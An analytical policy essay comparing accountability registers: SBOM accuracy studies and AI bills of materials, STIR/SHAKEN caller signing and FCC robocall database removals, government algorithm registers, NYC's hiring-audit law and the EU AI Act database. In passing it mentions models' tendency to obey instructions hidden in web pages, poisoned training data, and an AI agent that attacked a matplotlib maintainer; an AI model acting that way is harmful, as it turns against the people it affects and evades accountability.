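Researchers have found few SBOMs in public code. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (2025) cites one study that found 186 GitHub repositories with SBOMs and another that collected only 53 files from open-source projects. These studies searched in different ways, so the numbers do not show a trend. The largest collection it cites has 78,612 distinct files from the Software Heritage archive, which preserves source code from more than 1,782 hosting sites. Even this is a small number, since GitHub alone has millions of repositories.

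Counts of public files miss the SBOMs that companies send privately to customers. The counts also matter less than they used to, because GitHub now generates an SBOM on request for any repository whose owner has left dependency tracking on. A missing file is therefore easy to replace, so it matters more whether the replacement is correct.

### How accurate the files are

Bhuiyan and colleagues requested GitHub's SBOMs for 10,000 popular repositories, 1,000 in each of ten programming languages, and found that none met the 2021 minimum elements. Every file named the components and gave them identifiers, but none named a supplier for any top-level component. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that three other tool configurations, tested on JavaScript and Rust projects, never filled in the supplier field either. Without that field, the files don't show who is responsible for the components.

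Version numbers were less complete. In Swift, 98.8% of the SBOMs gave a version for every top-level component, but in Python only 29.9% did. The Python figure overstates the problem because a single missing version disqualifies the whole SBOM. The average Python project had versions for 78% of its components.

A filled-in field can still be wrong, so the researchers also worked out what 600 of the projects really contained, using each language's own installation tools or records. They compared the result with SBOMs from GitHub and three free generators. The table shows the average share of a project's real components that each tool found:

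| Tool | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GitHub | 57.3% | 38.2% | 86.7% |
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 66.4% | 98.4% | 80.3% |
| Trivy | 32.3% | 54.9% | 26.5% |
| Syft | 34.1% | 36.9% | 40.0% |

Suppose 40 of the hospital's 200 Java products contain the vulnerable Log4j, and each tool detects Log4j as often as it detects the average Java component. If the suppliers had used Microsoft's tool, the search would find 39 of the 40. If they had used Syft, it would find about 15, and 25 of the 185 products that looked safe, or roughly one in seven, would contain the flaw.

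The real figures could be better or worse, because Log4j may be easier or harder to detect than the average component. The tools scanned source code from outside, whereas a supplier can record components while it builds the product. The JavaScript results make the tools look better than they are, because the sample included only projects with a lockfile, which records the exact version of everything a project installs. *Mind the Gap* found that the tools' outputs differed more without a lockfile, and that the tools sometimes produced an empty SBOM.

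A buyer can get very different results for the same product from different tools. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an experiment in which nine tools examined one application and reported from 17 to 332 vulnerable components. The range is partly due to the tools using different lists of known flaws, so it overstates how much their results differ on what the application contains.

The two main SBOM formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that three tools could each describe the same project inconsistently when switched from one format to the other. In some cases, two tools also reported different checksums for the same file. A checksum is a value calculated from a file's contents, so two tools using the same method should get the same result.

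### Why the lists go wrong

Naming causes much of the trouble. A search for Log4j works only if the SBOM and the public warning use the same name for it, but naming conventions differ across tools and programming languages. Package URLs help by combining a component's source, name and version in one standard string. In the GitHub files, though, the string omitted the version unless the project had specified an exact one. Bhuiyan and colleagues looked up setuptools, a common Python component, in a public database of flaws. The database returned two flaws for the exact version, but all six ever recorded for setuptools when the version was left out, so the buyer could not tell which ones applied.

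Suppliers are even harder to name than components. The same free component may reach a buyer through several distributors, and it is unclear which of them is the supplier. In 2026 CISA replaced "supplier" with "producer", meaning whoever created the component, and asked for only one organisation per component. It conceded that some ambiguity would remain until people agree on how to identify software makers.

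The tools miss many components. When a project did not specify a version for a component, GitHub's tool left out everything that component depended on. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) found that Trivy and Syft picked up only the direct dependencies with an exact version from one common type of Python file. Tools can also list too much, for example by scanning folders that developers use only to test or release the software.

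Manually installed software is even harder to detect. *Software Dark Matter* examines more than 3,500 container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) from the public site Docker Hub. About half contained at least one manually installed package, and well-known SBOM tools missed 30% to 70% of these installations.

An SBOM also describes a single release. A supplier should issue a new one with each update, and the buyer has to match the file to the version it actually runs, which may be years old. As with the dead entries in UDDI, suppliers lose nothing when a file goes out of date. The problem is most extreme for cloud services, which change so often that CISA fears a new SBOM for each change could overwhelm both the provider and the customer.

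A complete and current list would still produce many irrelevant warnings, because a product may contain a flawed component but never use the part with the flaw, so an attacker can't exploit it. Suppliers can publish a separate notice, in a format called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), saying whether a flaw affects their product. This could save the hospital a lot of pointless work, but the supplier has to investigate each flaw and the hospital has to trust the answer.

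The programs that read SBOMs also introduce errors. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a research review, describes a comparison of Trivy and Grype, two programs that search SBOMs for known flaws. They reported widely different numbers of flaws for the same software, even though they used similar databases.

### Do buyers read them?

The evidence is weakest on how many buyers search the SBOMs they receive, which cannot be measured from studies of files and tools. CISA says a growing number of organisations analyse SBOMs, but gives no figures. The case that buyers seldom use them is therefore indirect. For example, GitHub leaves the supplier field empty, which suggests that few people rely on it, since they would probably have pressed GitHub to fill it in. Buyers may still use the rest of the SBOM, because they can search for vulnerabilities without the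 supplier field if the component has a good identifier.

Some supporters of SBOMs also worry about whether they are used. Allan Friedman, an early champion of the idea, argued in November 2026 that knowing what is inside software is only the beginning (Schleifer, 2026, *Software Transparency Is Changing*). The interview was partly about what organisations should do with SBOM data once they have it, which suggests that most may not already know.

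Defenders of software bills of materials usually reply to critics that adoption is at an early stage and the tools are improving. CISA and agencies from 13 other countries make this case strongly in their 2026 guidance. The 2021 guidance included a request that recipients tolerate mistakes. CISA dropped it from the new version because it believes technology has improved enough for recipients to expect accurate data.

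The studies published in the same year support only part of this. Microsoft's tool found nearly all the components of the Java projects, so a free tool can produce a nearly complete list. But no tool found more than about two thirds of the Python components, and a Python developer can't easily tell what is missing. *Mind the Gap* warns that European manufacturers will rely on tools like these to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act and could violate it without knowing.

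The newness of SBOMs also only partly explains their low use. SPDX dates from 2010 and the first version of CycloneDX from 2017, according to *Wild SBOMs* (2025). Pressure on suppliers is more recent. *Software Bills of Materials in Maven Central* (2025), a study of the main public library of Java components, found no SBOM there from before 2019 and cites earlier work describing adoption as limited but rising. The European duty will be a better test, because manufacturers will face fines and regulators will have the power to ask for the files, though it is unclear whether regulators will ask often enough to find the errors.

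### Bills of materials for AI

CISA argued in 2023 that AI is software, so SBOMs should include AI models and the data they depend on, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). The main formats have since added support for AI. CycloneDX did so for machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added sections for AI and datasets in 2024. The GitHub files that Bhuiyan and colleagues examined used an older version of SPDX without those sections.

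In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries agreed on voluntary guidelines for what an SBOM for AI should contain (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). The guidelines sort the information into seven groups: the SBOM itself, the whole AI system, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure it runs on, its security and its performance. A model's entry should include its producer, version, identifier and training methods, and a hash, which is a checksum of the model's files. A dataset's entry should record where the data came from and whether it includes personal or copyrighted material.

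Such a list could be useful in much the same way as the hospital's SBOMs. If researchers found that someone had planted malicious examples in a popular training dataset, a company could search for the AI products whose models were trained on it. But most of the problems with ordinary SBOMs would also apply, and some would be worse.

Naming is one of these problems. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) points out that Hugging Face model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, don't have to link to the datasets or earlier models behind them. The links also have no standard form, which leads to inconsistent names. A hash avoids the problem for exact copies, but even slight further training changes a model's hash completely, so searching for a flawed model's hash would miss every product that uses a modified version. To find those products, the buyer would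 also need a record of which model each version came from. The G7 guidelines call for this history, but mainly as part of a general description, which would be harder for software to search than a separate field.

Hidden components are probably a bigger problem for AI than for ordinary software. A scanner can find at least some of a program's components by examining its files, but it cannot recover a list of training datasets from a finished model, so the buyer has to rely on the developer's account. Many suppliers don't even have the model's files, because they send requests to a model that runs on another company's computers. Under the guidelines, these suppliers should mark the hash as unknown. This would be common, since nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied rely on model families offered in this way.

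Hosted models can also change without any action by the firms that build products on them, which leaves those firms' SBOMs out of date. Even the developer may be slow to update its own description of a model, as Chan and colleagues found with GPT-4.

It is less clear how warnings about flaws would work. Log4j's maintainers could fix its flaw in a new version, and buyers could check whether they had that version. Many weaknesses of AI models, such as a tendency to obey instructions hidden in a web page, affect most models to some degree. A warning about such a weakness would apply to almost every product on the list, so it would not help a buyer decide what to fix first.

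The G7 agencies considered adding a field for how autonomous a system is, partly because of AI agents, but left it out because countries may deal with autonomy differently. The guidelines also have fields for the producers of a system and its models but none for the deployer or principal. An SBOM for the agent that attacked matplotlib's maintainer could have listed every model it used, and he still would not have known who was running it.

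## Caller identification and the register of US phone companies

US phone networks must refuse calls that come directly from a phone company missing from a federal register, whereas nobody blocks a program because it lacks an SBOM. The FCC opened the register in 2021, the same year that large phone companies had to start signing caller ID cryptographically. Both measures are aimed at illegal robocalls, which are automated calls that usually play a recorded or artificial voice, and at spoofing, in which a caller displays someone else's number.

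### How a phone company signs a call

The signing system is called STIR/SHAKEN, after two technical standards. Suppose a dentist's office calls a patient. The office's phone company creates a digital token that contains the office's number, the company's own identity and a letter (A, B or C) for how well it knows the caller. It signs the token with a private key and sends it with the call. The patient's phone company uses the matching public key to check that nobody has altered the token. It can then use the result to help decide whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

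The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal to tighten the system, sets out what each letter means:

| Level | What the signing company asserts |
|---|---|
| A | It put the call onto the network, knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number |
| B | It put the call onto the network and knows the customer, but has not verified the link to the number |
| C | It cannot meet the conditions for A or B, for example because it is relaying a call from abroad |

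The signing company claims that the number is genuine only when it uses level A. The signature proves which company made the claim, but the receiving company can't check whether the claim is true. The technical standard largely lets each signing company decide what counts as a customer's right to use a number.

A company needs a certificate to sign calls. An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), sets the conditions for getting one and can withdraw a company's permission to sign. More than 1,900 companies had permission in 2025, according to STI-GA (2026).

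### The Robocall Mitigation Database

Every company that carries US calls must file an entry in the register, the Robocall Mitigation Database. The entry identifies the business, states whether it signs calls and describes its plan for preventing illegal robocalls. The company must report changes within ten business days and confirm the entry by 1 March each year. These rules come from the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), which counted more than 11,000 filings in July 2026. That is several times the number of companies with permission to sign, partly because resellers without their own networks must file but do not have to sign.

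The FCC registers phone companies, so it doesn't need an entry for every caller. Thousands of networks also act as gatekeepers, because each has to check the companies that hand it calls. CB radio had no such gatekeepers, because an unlicensed operator could transmit without anyone else's cooperation.

### How many calls arrive signed

Most of the published figures come from vendors of call-screening services. One of them, Pindrop, reported that the share of calls that arrived signed rose from about 24% in April 2021 to 36% at the June deadline, then stayed there until at least September. Another, TNS, found that 85% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, but only 17.5% of traffic between smaller ones. The two vendors measured different calls, so their figures can't be combined to show a trend.

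Old equipment explains part of the gap. The tokens travel only over networks that use internet technology, and a call that crosses an older segment loses its token, as *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) explains. Engineers have proposed sending the token separately over the internet, but companies along the route would have to adopt the extra system. When the FCC asked for comments on how well signing works, eight respondents blamed older segments and five blamed undeserved A ratings, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*. (TransNexus is also a vendor.)

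### Complaints before and after

Complaints about spoofing have fallen by almost half since 2020, the last full year before the signing deadline. The figures below are from the FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025), a report to Congress:

| Subject of complaint | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | Change, 2020–2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Misleading caller ID | 53,763 | 31,594 | 29,180 | −46% |
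| Automated or recorded calls, and junk faxes | 38,657 | 31,042 | 33,137 | −14% |
| Sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call list | 92,043 | 57,917 | 73,028 | −21% |

Spoofing complaints fell furthest, and they kept falling in 2024 while the other two kinds rose. One would expect this if signing made spoofing harder and callers switched to real numbers. It is weak evidence, though, because one complaint can count in several rows and people often can't tell whether a number is fake.

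Joshua Bercu, who directs the phone industry's tracing group, told Congress that complaints to the FCC about unwanted calls had fallen more than 77% from their 2018 peak (Bercu (2025)). He also cited data from the vendor YouMail showing about 50% fewer scam robocalls than in March 2021. Both peaks came before the signing deadline, so signing cannot have started either decline. Companies were also adopting other defences at the same time. *Robocalls* (2026), a study of calls in several countries, notes that researchers who were optimistic about STIR/SHAKEN in 2020 later published explanations of why it had not reduced robocalls.

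### Companies that vouch without checking

Two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary in 2024, voters received calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to encourage them not to vote. The calls displayed the number of a local political operative who had nothing to do with them. A phone company, Lingo Telecom, had signed 3,978 of these calls at level A, relying on its customer's assurance about the numbers.

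The FCC fined Steve Kramer, who was behind the calls, $6 million. It proposed a $2 million penalty for Lingo, which settled. But the government collected no penalties in 2024 under the main law on robocalls and spoofing, and the FCC referred Kramer's unpaid fine to the Justice Department.

The frequency of false vouching is hard to measure. Numeracle, a vendor of caller-identity services, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls carry an A, but many of those ratings may be correct, because a scammer who rents a number has a right to use it. The American Bankers Association studied 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. Any A given to these calls was wrong, but a B wasn't necessarily wrong, because that rating doesn't cover the caller's right to use the number.

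TNS found stronger evidence in calls from invalid numbers, which no customer can have a right to use. In the first half of 2025, some of the largest carriers signed about 8% of their calls from such numbers at level A, and smaller carriers signed 57% of theirs at that level. These figures also come from a vendor, but they suggest that many companies sign at level A without checking the number.

The FCC thinks unclear rules are the main cause. A business may get its numbers from one company and place its calls through another, which has no record of who holds the numbers. If the business buys service from a reseller, the company that signs the call may know only the reseller. The FCC wants to define acceptable checks, such as a certificate from the company that issued the number. Stricter definitions would help confused companies but have less effect on those that profit from robocalls.

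STI-GA has been reluctant to punish false vouching. By May 2026, it had never on its own initiative permanently withdrawn a company's permission to sign calls, except over unpaid fees or missing revenue data. In 2025, 99 companies lost permission for not paying and 99 for not supplying the data, though some later regained permission. STI-GA can see when a company hasn't paid, but it relies on formal complaints to learn about false ratings. The FCC has proposed that STI-GA get information directly from the tracing group and call-screening firms.

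### Removals from the register

In December 2024 the FCC took action against more than 2,000 filings that broke its rules. On 6 August 2025 it removed 185 companies from the register. According to the FCC (2025), they had ignored repeated warnings and had apparently either taken part in illegal robocall campaigns or failed to help investigators. On 25 August it removed another 1,203 for not keeping their filings accurate. Other networks had two business days to stop accepting calls directly from them.

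The two orders covered about 13.7% of all filings, by the vendor TransNexus' count (*FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs*, 2025), so the FCC judged at least that share of the register defective. FCC staff also often find robocall plans with hardly any content, and some companies upload documents that software cannot search, perhaps deliberately. One filing contained extensive personal information about someone unconnected with the company that submitted it.

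The removals probably disconnected fewer active robocallers than the total suggests. STI-GA compared the 2,000 filings with its own list and found only 52 possible matches. Seven of those companies had lost permission to sign calls by the end of the year. Some of the others may have carried illegal calls as resellers, but many could have been small or inactive firms that had neglected their paperwork.

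Enforcement has continued on a smaller scale. *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026) reports that on 13 November 2026 the FCC removed eight companies that had ignored requests to help trace suspected illegal calls. That brought the total removed since January 2025 to a little over 1,400, nearly all of them under the two August orders.

Removal is a more credible threat than a fine, because the FCC doesn't have to collect anything. But a removed company's honest customers may lose their service, although networks must still accept emergency calls. New companies can also be harmed. During the 2025 government shutdown, the FCC databases that STI-GA's administrator relies on to vet applicants were unavailable or out of date, so applicants had to wait until the government reopened.

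### Coming back under a new name

A removed company needs the FCC's consent to file again, but its owners can set up another company. In 2023 the FCC linked One Owl Telecom to two companies that had already received cease-and-desist letters. All three had the same staff, internet addresses and customers. The FCC is also investigating whether people file entries for companies that do not exist, so that removed operators can resume calling under those names.

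Official fees are too low to discourage this. The smallest companies pay STI-GA $450 a year, and the FCC's planned $100 annual fee for the register had not taken effect by July 2026. The FCC can fine a company $10,000 for a false filing, but a shell company can disappear without paying.

The mass removals evidently didn't stop new companies from carrying suspect calls. In 2024 the tracing group identified 714 phone companies in its traces of suspected illegal robocalls, 275 of them for the first time, according to Industry Traceback Group (2025). In 2025 it found an average of at least 30 new ones a month, or about 360 a year, according to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*. Some were presumably honest newcomers whose customers had misbehaved, so these figures don't measure re-entry.

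The FCC is considering whether to require phone companies to have a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the company does not. Banks would vet applicants, and anyone starting again under a new name would need a new letter. The requirement would also burden honest start-ups, and the FCC has asked whether to exempt companies that have operated for three years. If a register of AI deployers listed only companies and not who controlled them, a banned deployer could similarly return as a new company.

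The FCC currently hides removed entries from public view. It has asked whether to display them with a "removed" label instead, which would help other networks recognise companies whose calls they must refuse. The MCP registry already keeps deleted servers on record similarly.

### Identified but not trustworthy

Even perfect vouching would let many fraudulent calls through. A scammer can open an account under a real company's name, rent a number and correctly receive an A. When the FCC (2025) proposed that phones display verified names, it said that authentication can reveal whether a number is fake but often not who is calling. A verified name would help people recognise their bank, but it would be little help in judging whether an unfamiliar caller was honest.

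The tracing group's 2025 findings suggest that false A ratings on spoofed numbers are only a small part of the problem. About 75 traces that year involved a spoofed number with an A, or roughly 1.5% of the total if the group carried out about as many US traces as in 2024, when it did 5,014. The group does not trace a random sample of calls, but the figure is consistent with many illegal callers using numbers they are entitled to use.

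Criminals can also take over someone else's identity. Phone companies blamed a hacked customer system or account in about 7% of completed traces in 2024, though blaming a hack is also a convenient excuse. In 2025, about 45 traces led to spoofed calls with an A from a hacked calling platform. Signed web requests from AI agents would have the same weakness, since a valid signature doesn't show that the agent's owner is honest or still controls the agent.

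### Faster tracing

The best case for signing is that it helps investigators find where a call came from. Without a signature, the tracing group asks the company that delivered the call which company passed it on, then asks that earlier company the same question, and so on back along the chain. Traces averaged 4.9 such steps in 2024. Companies have 24 hours to answer each request, so a five-step trace could take five days. A signature can immediately identify a company at or near the start of the chain.

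In 2024 the group found a signing company on the call's route in 70% of traces. It reported that the signer was the company where the call originated in 55%, but did not specify whether that was 55% of all traces or of those with a signer. If the latter, the signature identified the originating company in about 39% of all traces. In other cases a company further along the route had signed the call, sometimes at level A, which only the originating company may use.

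Investigators use the system, whereas most local police don't use Remote ID. Law enforcement agencies referred more than 800 of the 5,014 traces in 2024, and the group received 330 subpoenas and similar demands, up from 198 the year before. But the share of completed robocall traces in which the phone company warned or cut off the caller fell from 84% to 69%.

A trace normally ends at the company that served the caller, and investigators can learn the caller's name only if that company recorded it accurately. The FCC already requires phone companies to know their customers, but the rule does not specify what they must check. In April 2026 the FCC asked for comments on what information companies should collect from customers, how they should verify it and how long they should keep it.

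## Registers of government algorithms and high-risk AI

Several governments have started public lists of the algorithms their own agencies use, so that citizens, journalists and auditors can examine them. A department that never registers an algorithm can keep using it, because nobody has to check the list before the algorithm affects someone's benefits or visa. By contrast, a phone company that the FCC removes from its register can no longer hand calls directly to other networks. The EU is preparing a database that will also cover high-risk AI from private companies.

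### The UK's transparency records

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a form on which UK public bodies describe their algorithmic tools. According to Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published*, the records cover the technology behind each tool, the data used to train it and how officials manage its risks. The government publishes them one at a time on its website, GOV.UK.

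Public bodies could use the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) voluntarily from early 2022. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to use it. Ten months later, the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) set out which organisations and tools this covered. Official accounts differ on when the requirement began. The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) dates it to 2024, but *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, on the OECD's AI site, dates it to 2025.

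Few records appeared at first. There must have been about six in spring 2024, because the government counted 59 in May 2025 and had added 53 of them in the previous 12 months. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, complained that there had been only 33 in January and warned that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk. The latest figure comes from Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, which collected 136 records from 73 public bodies.

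| Date | Records | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| Spring 2024 | about 6 | Calculated from the May 2025 figures |
| January 2025 | 33 | Public Accounts Committee |
| May 2025 | 59 | UK government |
| April 2026 | 125 | *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* |
| August 2026 | 136 | Tesseract Academy |

Officials have reasons to publish records slowly. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* warns that publishing some information could endanger safety, hamper the police, damage a supplier's business or help people cheat the system. Someone therefore has to check each record before it goes online. These checks are sensible, but they also give a reluctant department an excuse to delay.

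Outside pressure probably helped increase registrations. In late November 2024 The Guardian reported that no central government department had registered an AI system since the government announced the requirement. About two months later the register held 33 records. But the scope policy came out during the same period, and departments had presumably begun writing some of the records before the article appeared, so the increase can't all be due to the article.

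A deadline seems to have helped too. The government promised to publish a record by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool its departments had identified by March of that year, and it says it did. The register grew by about six records a month between May 2025 and April 2026, then by fewer than three a month until August. Growth may have slowed because departments had cleared their backlog, or because they relaxed once the deadline passed.

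Meeting this target did not make the register complete, because the promise left out the public bodies attached to departments and covered only tools that the departments had found themselves. A spreadsheet model that an official did not recognise as an algorithmic tool could be missing from both the register and the list the government used to measure its progress.

It is also unclear how many people read the records. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* describes a March 2026 evaluation of how well the records increase public understanding and trust. The service analysed the published records, which can show whether a record is clear but not whether anyone has read it.

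### How complete the lists are

Auditors can measure a register's completeness by comparing it with a separately compiled list. The Netherlands Court of Audit did this in 2024. It asked 70 central government organisations about their AI, and they reported 433 systems. Only 5% of these were in the public algorithm register that the Dutch government had opened in December 2022. The law did not yet require registration and some of the systems were still experiments, so leaving a system out did not usually break any rule.

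An executive order of December 2020 has required US federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, but 15 of the 20 inventories had gaps or errors. The requirement evidently got most agencies to file an inventory but did much less to make the contents reliable. Agencies could also overlook uses, since they compiled the lists themselves.

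New York City publishes a similar annual list of its agencies' tools. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that a state audit drew attention to the city's reliance on agencies to report their own tools, and that a city spokesman responded that the March 2026 list documented a record number. That record could mean that agencies had reported more fully or just that they were using more AI, and the same doubt applies to the growth of the UK register.

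Since February 2025, many Australian federal agencies have had to publish a statement about their use of AI, which each agency posts on its own website. Researchers led by the University of Sydney found that many of these statements were hard to find or told readers little, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). A central register would make the statements easy to find but would not make them more informative.

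### New York's hiring law

New York City also relies on scattered disclosures, rather than a register, to check the software that employers use to choose staff. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer that screens people with an automated tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*). Each employer posts the results on its own website, so anyone who wants an overall picture has to search site by site.

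The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. If the tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's rate is three quarters of the men's. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that this measures only one type of bias, and only for a narrow set of groups. An audit would not reveal whether the tool was unfair to disabled applicants.

Few employers published anything. Two months after the law took effect, the Cybersecurity Law Report could find results from only five companies, even with tips from lawyers and auditors (Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*). For *Null Compliance*, student investigators then checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, or less than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

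Employers have a reason not to disclose their results, because a poor one could give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation, which is trivial for a large company. CB radio operators faced a similar choice, because getting a licence made it easier for the FCC to fine them.

### Null compliance

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools. Others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. An employer can reason that its recruiters merely glance at the software's score and make the final decision. Each employer makes this judgment itself and does not have to disclose it.

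*Null Compliance* uses its title phrase for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or in breach. The investigators found 18 audit reports among 391 employers. If 20 of those employers used tools covered by the law, only two were in breach, but if 200 did, 182 were.

An agency with the power to ask questions can resolve some of this ambiguity, but New York's did not use that power well. The state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in an audit published in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem among 32 companies. The auditors also reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the department had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*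 (2026). Several of the 17 may concern a single company, and none is proven, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the department's reviews were superficial.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the audit also criticised the department for handling complaints inconsistently and for its lack of proactive enforcement. Complaints are a poor way to find employers who give no notice, since their applicants may not know that software rejected them. The department has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations.

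Better inspections would help. Lawmakers could also require firms that consider themselves exempt to say so, and a missing declaration would then be a warning sign. The EU has partly adopted this idea.

### The EU database

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The Act calls the company that develops a system and puts it on the market its provider. The European Commission's *Article 49* page sets out who must register:

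| Who | What they must register | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system listed in Annex III | Itself and the system | Everyone |
| Provider that judges its own system exempt | Itself and the system | Everyone |
| Public authority that uses a high-risk system | Itself and its use of the system | Everyone |
| Any of these, for police, migration or border systems | A shorter entry | The Commission and certain national authorities |

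Systems for critical infrastructure, such as software that controls a water supply, go into national registers instead. Private companies that only use a high-risk system do not have to register, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Commission's prototype database.

The EU register would therefore list the firm that sells a hiring tool but not the shops and banks that use it to choose staff. New York's law instead puts the duty on the employer. A rejected applicant in Paris could look up the tool in the EU register only if she already knew which one the employer had used.

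A provider must prove its identity before registering, which is a stricter check than anyone makes on an agent card. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires the provider's entry for a high-risk system to describe the system's purpose, the information it uses and how it works, and to include a declaration that it complies with the law. A public authority must add a summary of its assessment of how the system affects people's fundamental rights. *Article 71* requires the public part of the register to be easy to search and machine-readable, so researchers should be able to analyse the whole list and not just individual entries.

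The restricted part contains much less. A police or border system's entry leaves out the description of its data and logic, and the authority that uses the system does not have to enter the summary of its rights assessment. Secrecy about some police methods is reasonable, but even the officials who can read the restricted entries would have to request the missing information separately.

### The entry for exempt systems

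Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a system that falls under one of the listed uses but does not pose a significant risk. For example, a program that only converts job applications into a standard format might qualify. The provider makes this assessment itself but must still register the system in the database.

This reduces the problem of null compliance, because the public can see when a provider claims the exemption, and an inspector has grounds to ask why a hiring product has no entry of either kind. Some ambiguity remains, since a provider can still avoid registering by deciding that its product does not fall under any of the listed uses.

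In late 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the entry for exempt systems in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that industry largely welcomed the idea, but civil society groups and some legislators feared it would create a loophole. The proposal was not adopted, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Parliament approved an amended text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026).

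The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has been in force since 27 July. It keeps the registry entry for AI systems that providers consider exempt, which it calls "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But it deletes two of the entry's nine items, the short summary of why the provider considered the system exempt and the list of countries where the system was available. Statewatch's *Annex II* preserves the original wording of both.

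A public entry will still identify the provider, the system, its purpose and the legal condition on which the exemption rests. A journalist will see, for example, that a company considers its hiring tool exempt because it performs only a narrow task, but not the company's argument for this. National authorities can ask for the full assessment, so the entries may be most useful to inspectors deciding which companies to check. The restricted entries for police and border systems omit even the condition.

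### Delays and unregistered systems

Only the prototype of the database exists so far. The Commission now plans to open the full database in the second half of 2027, according to *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (Henning, 2026). Unlike the robot register that Parliament requested in 2017, this database is one the Commission has a clear legal duty to build.

The omnibus also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. EU lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the first standard for high-risk systems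 came out only in October 2026.

However, the omnibus did not postpone the duty to register in Article 49. Henning noted that companies might therefore have had to register by 2 August 2026, although the database did not exist. A company could argue that it cannot yet know whether it has to register, because the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. That reading seems more practical, but the text is ambiguous.

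Older systems may cause a more lasting gap in registration. A high-risk system already on the market before the new date will fall under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Under the omnibus, selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same design. An employer could therefore buy an unregistered hiring tool in 2029 if the provider first sold it in November 2027 and has not significantly changed its design since. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

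Critics quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* fear companies will rush risky products to market before the deadline. Frequent software updates should limit the benefit of doing this, but companies may argue that each update is too small to count. The FCC expected a similar gap for older CB radios when it considered automatic identifiers.

### AI agents in the database

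The AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. According to the European Commission, its existing definitions already cover them, and the high-risk rules apply to an agent that meets the usual tests. (The omnibus does mention "Agentic AI" in a new list of codes, but those codes describe what the organisations that inspect AI systems are qualified to assess.)

The main test is the system's intended purpose. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 a system is not high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose matches none of the listed uses. A company that sells an agent for ranking job applicants would have to register it, but one that sells a general office assistant probably would not, even if some managers use it to rank applicants. An employer that repurposed the assistant to rank applicants could become its provider under the Act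 and have to register it, but many employers would probably not realise this.

Under the draft guidelines, providers can't avoid registration by dividing the work among several agents, because connected agents count as one system. The law firm Cuatrecasas adds that a component cannot use the Article 6(3) exemption if the larger system's combined output materially influences a decision about a person. For example, if one agent reads applications, a second scores them and a third writes the shortlist, the provider could not exempt the first merely because it does clerical work.

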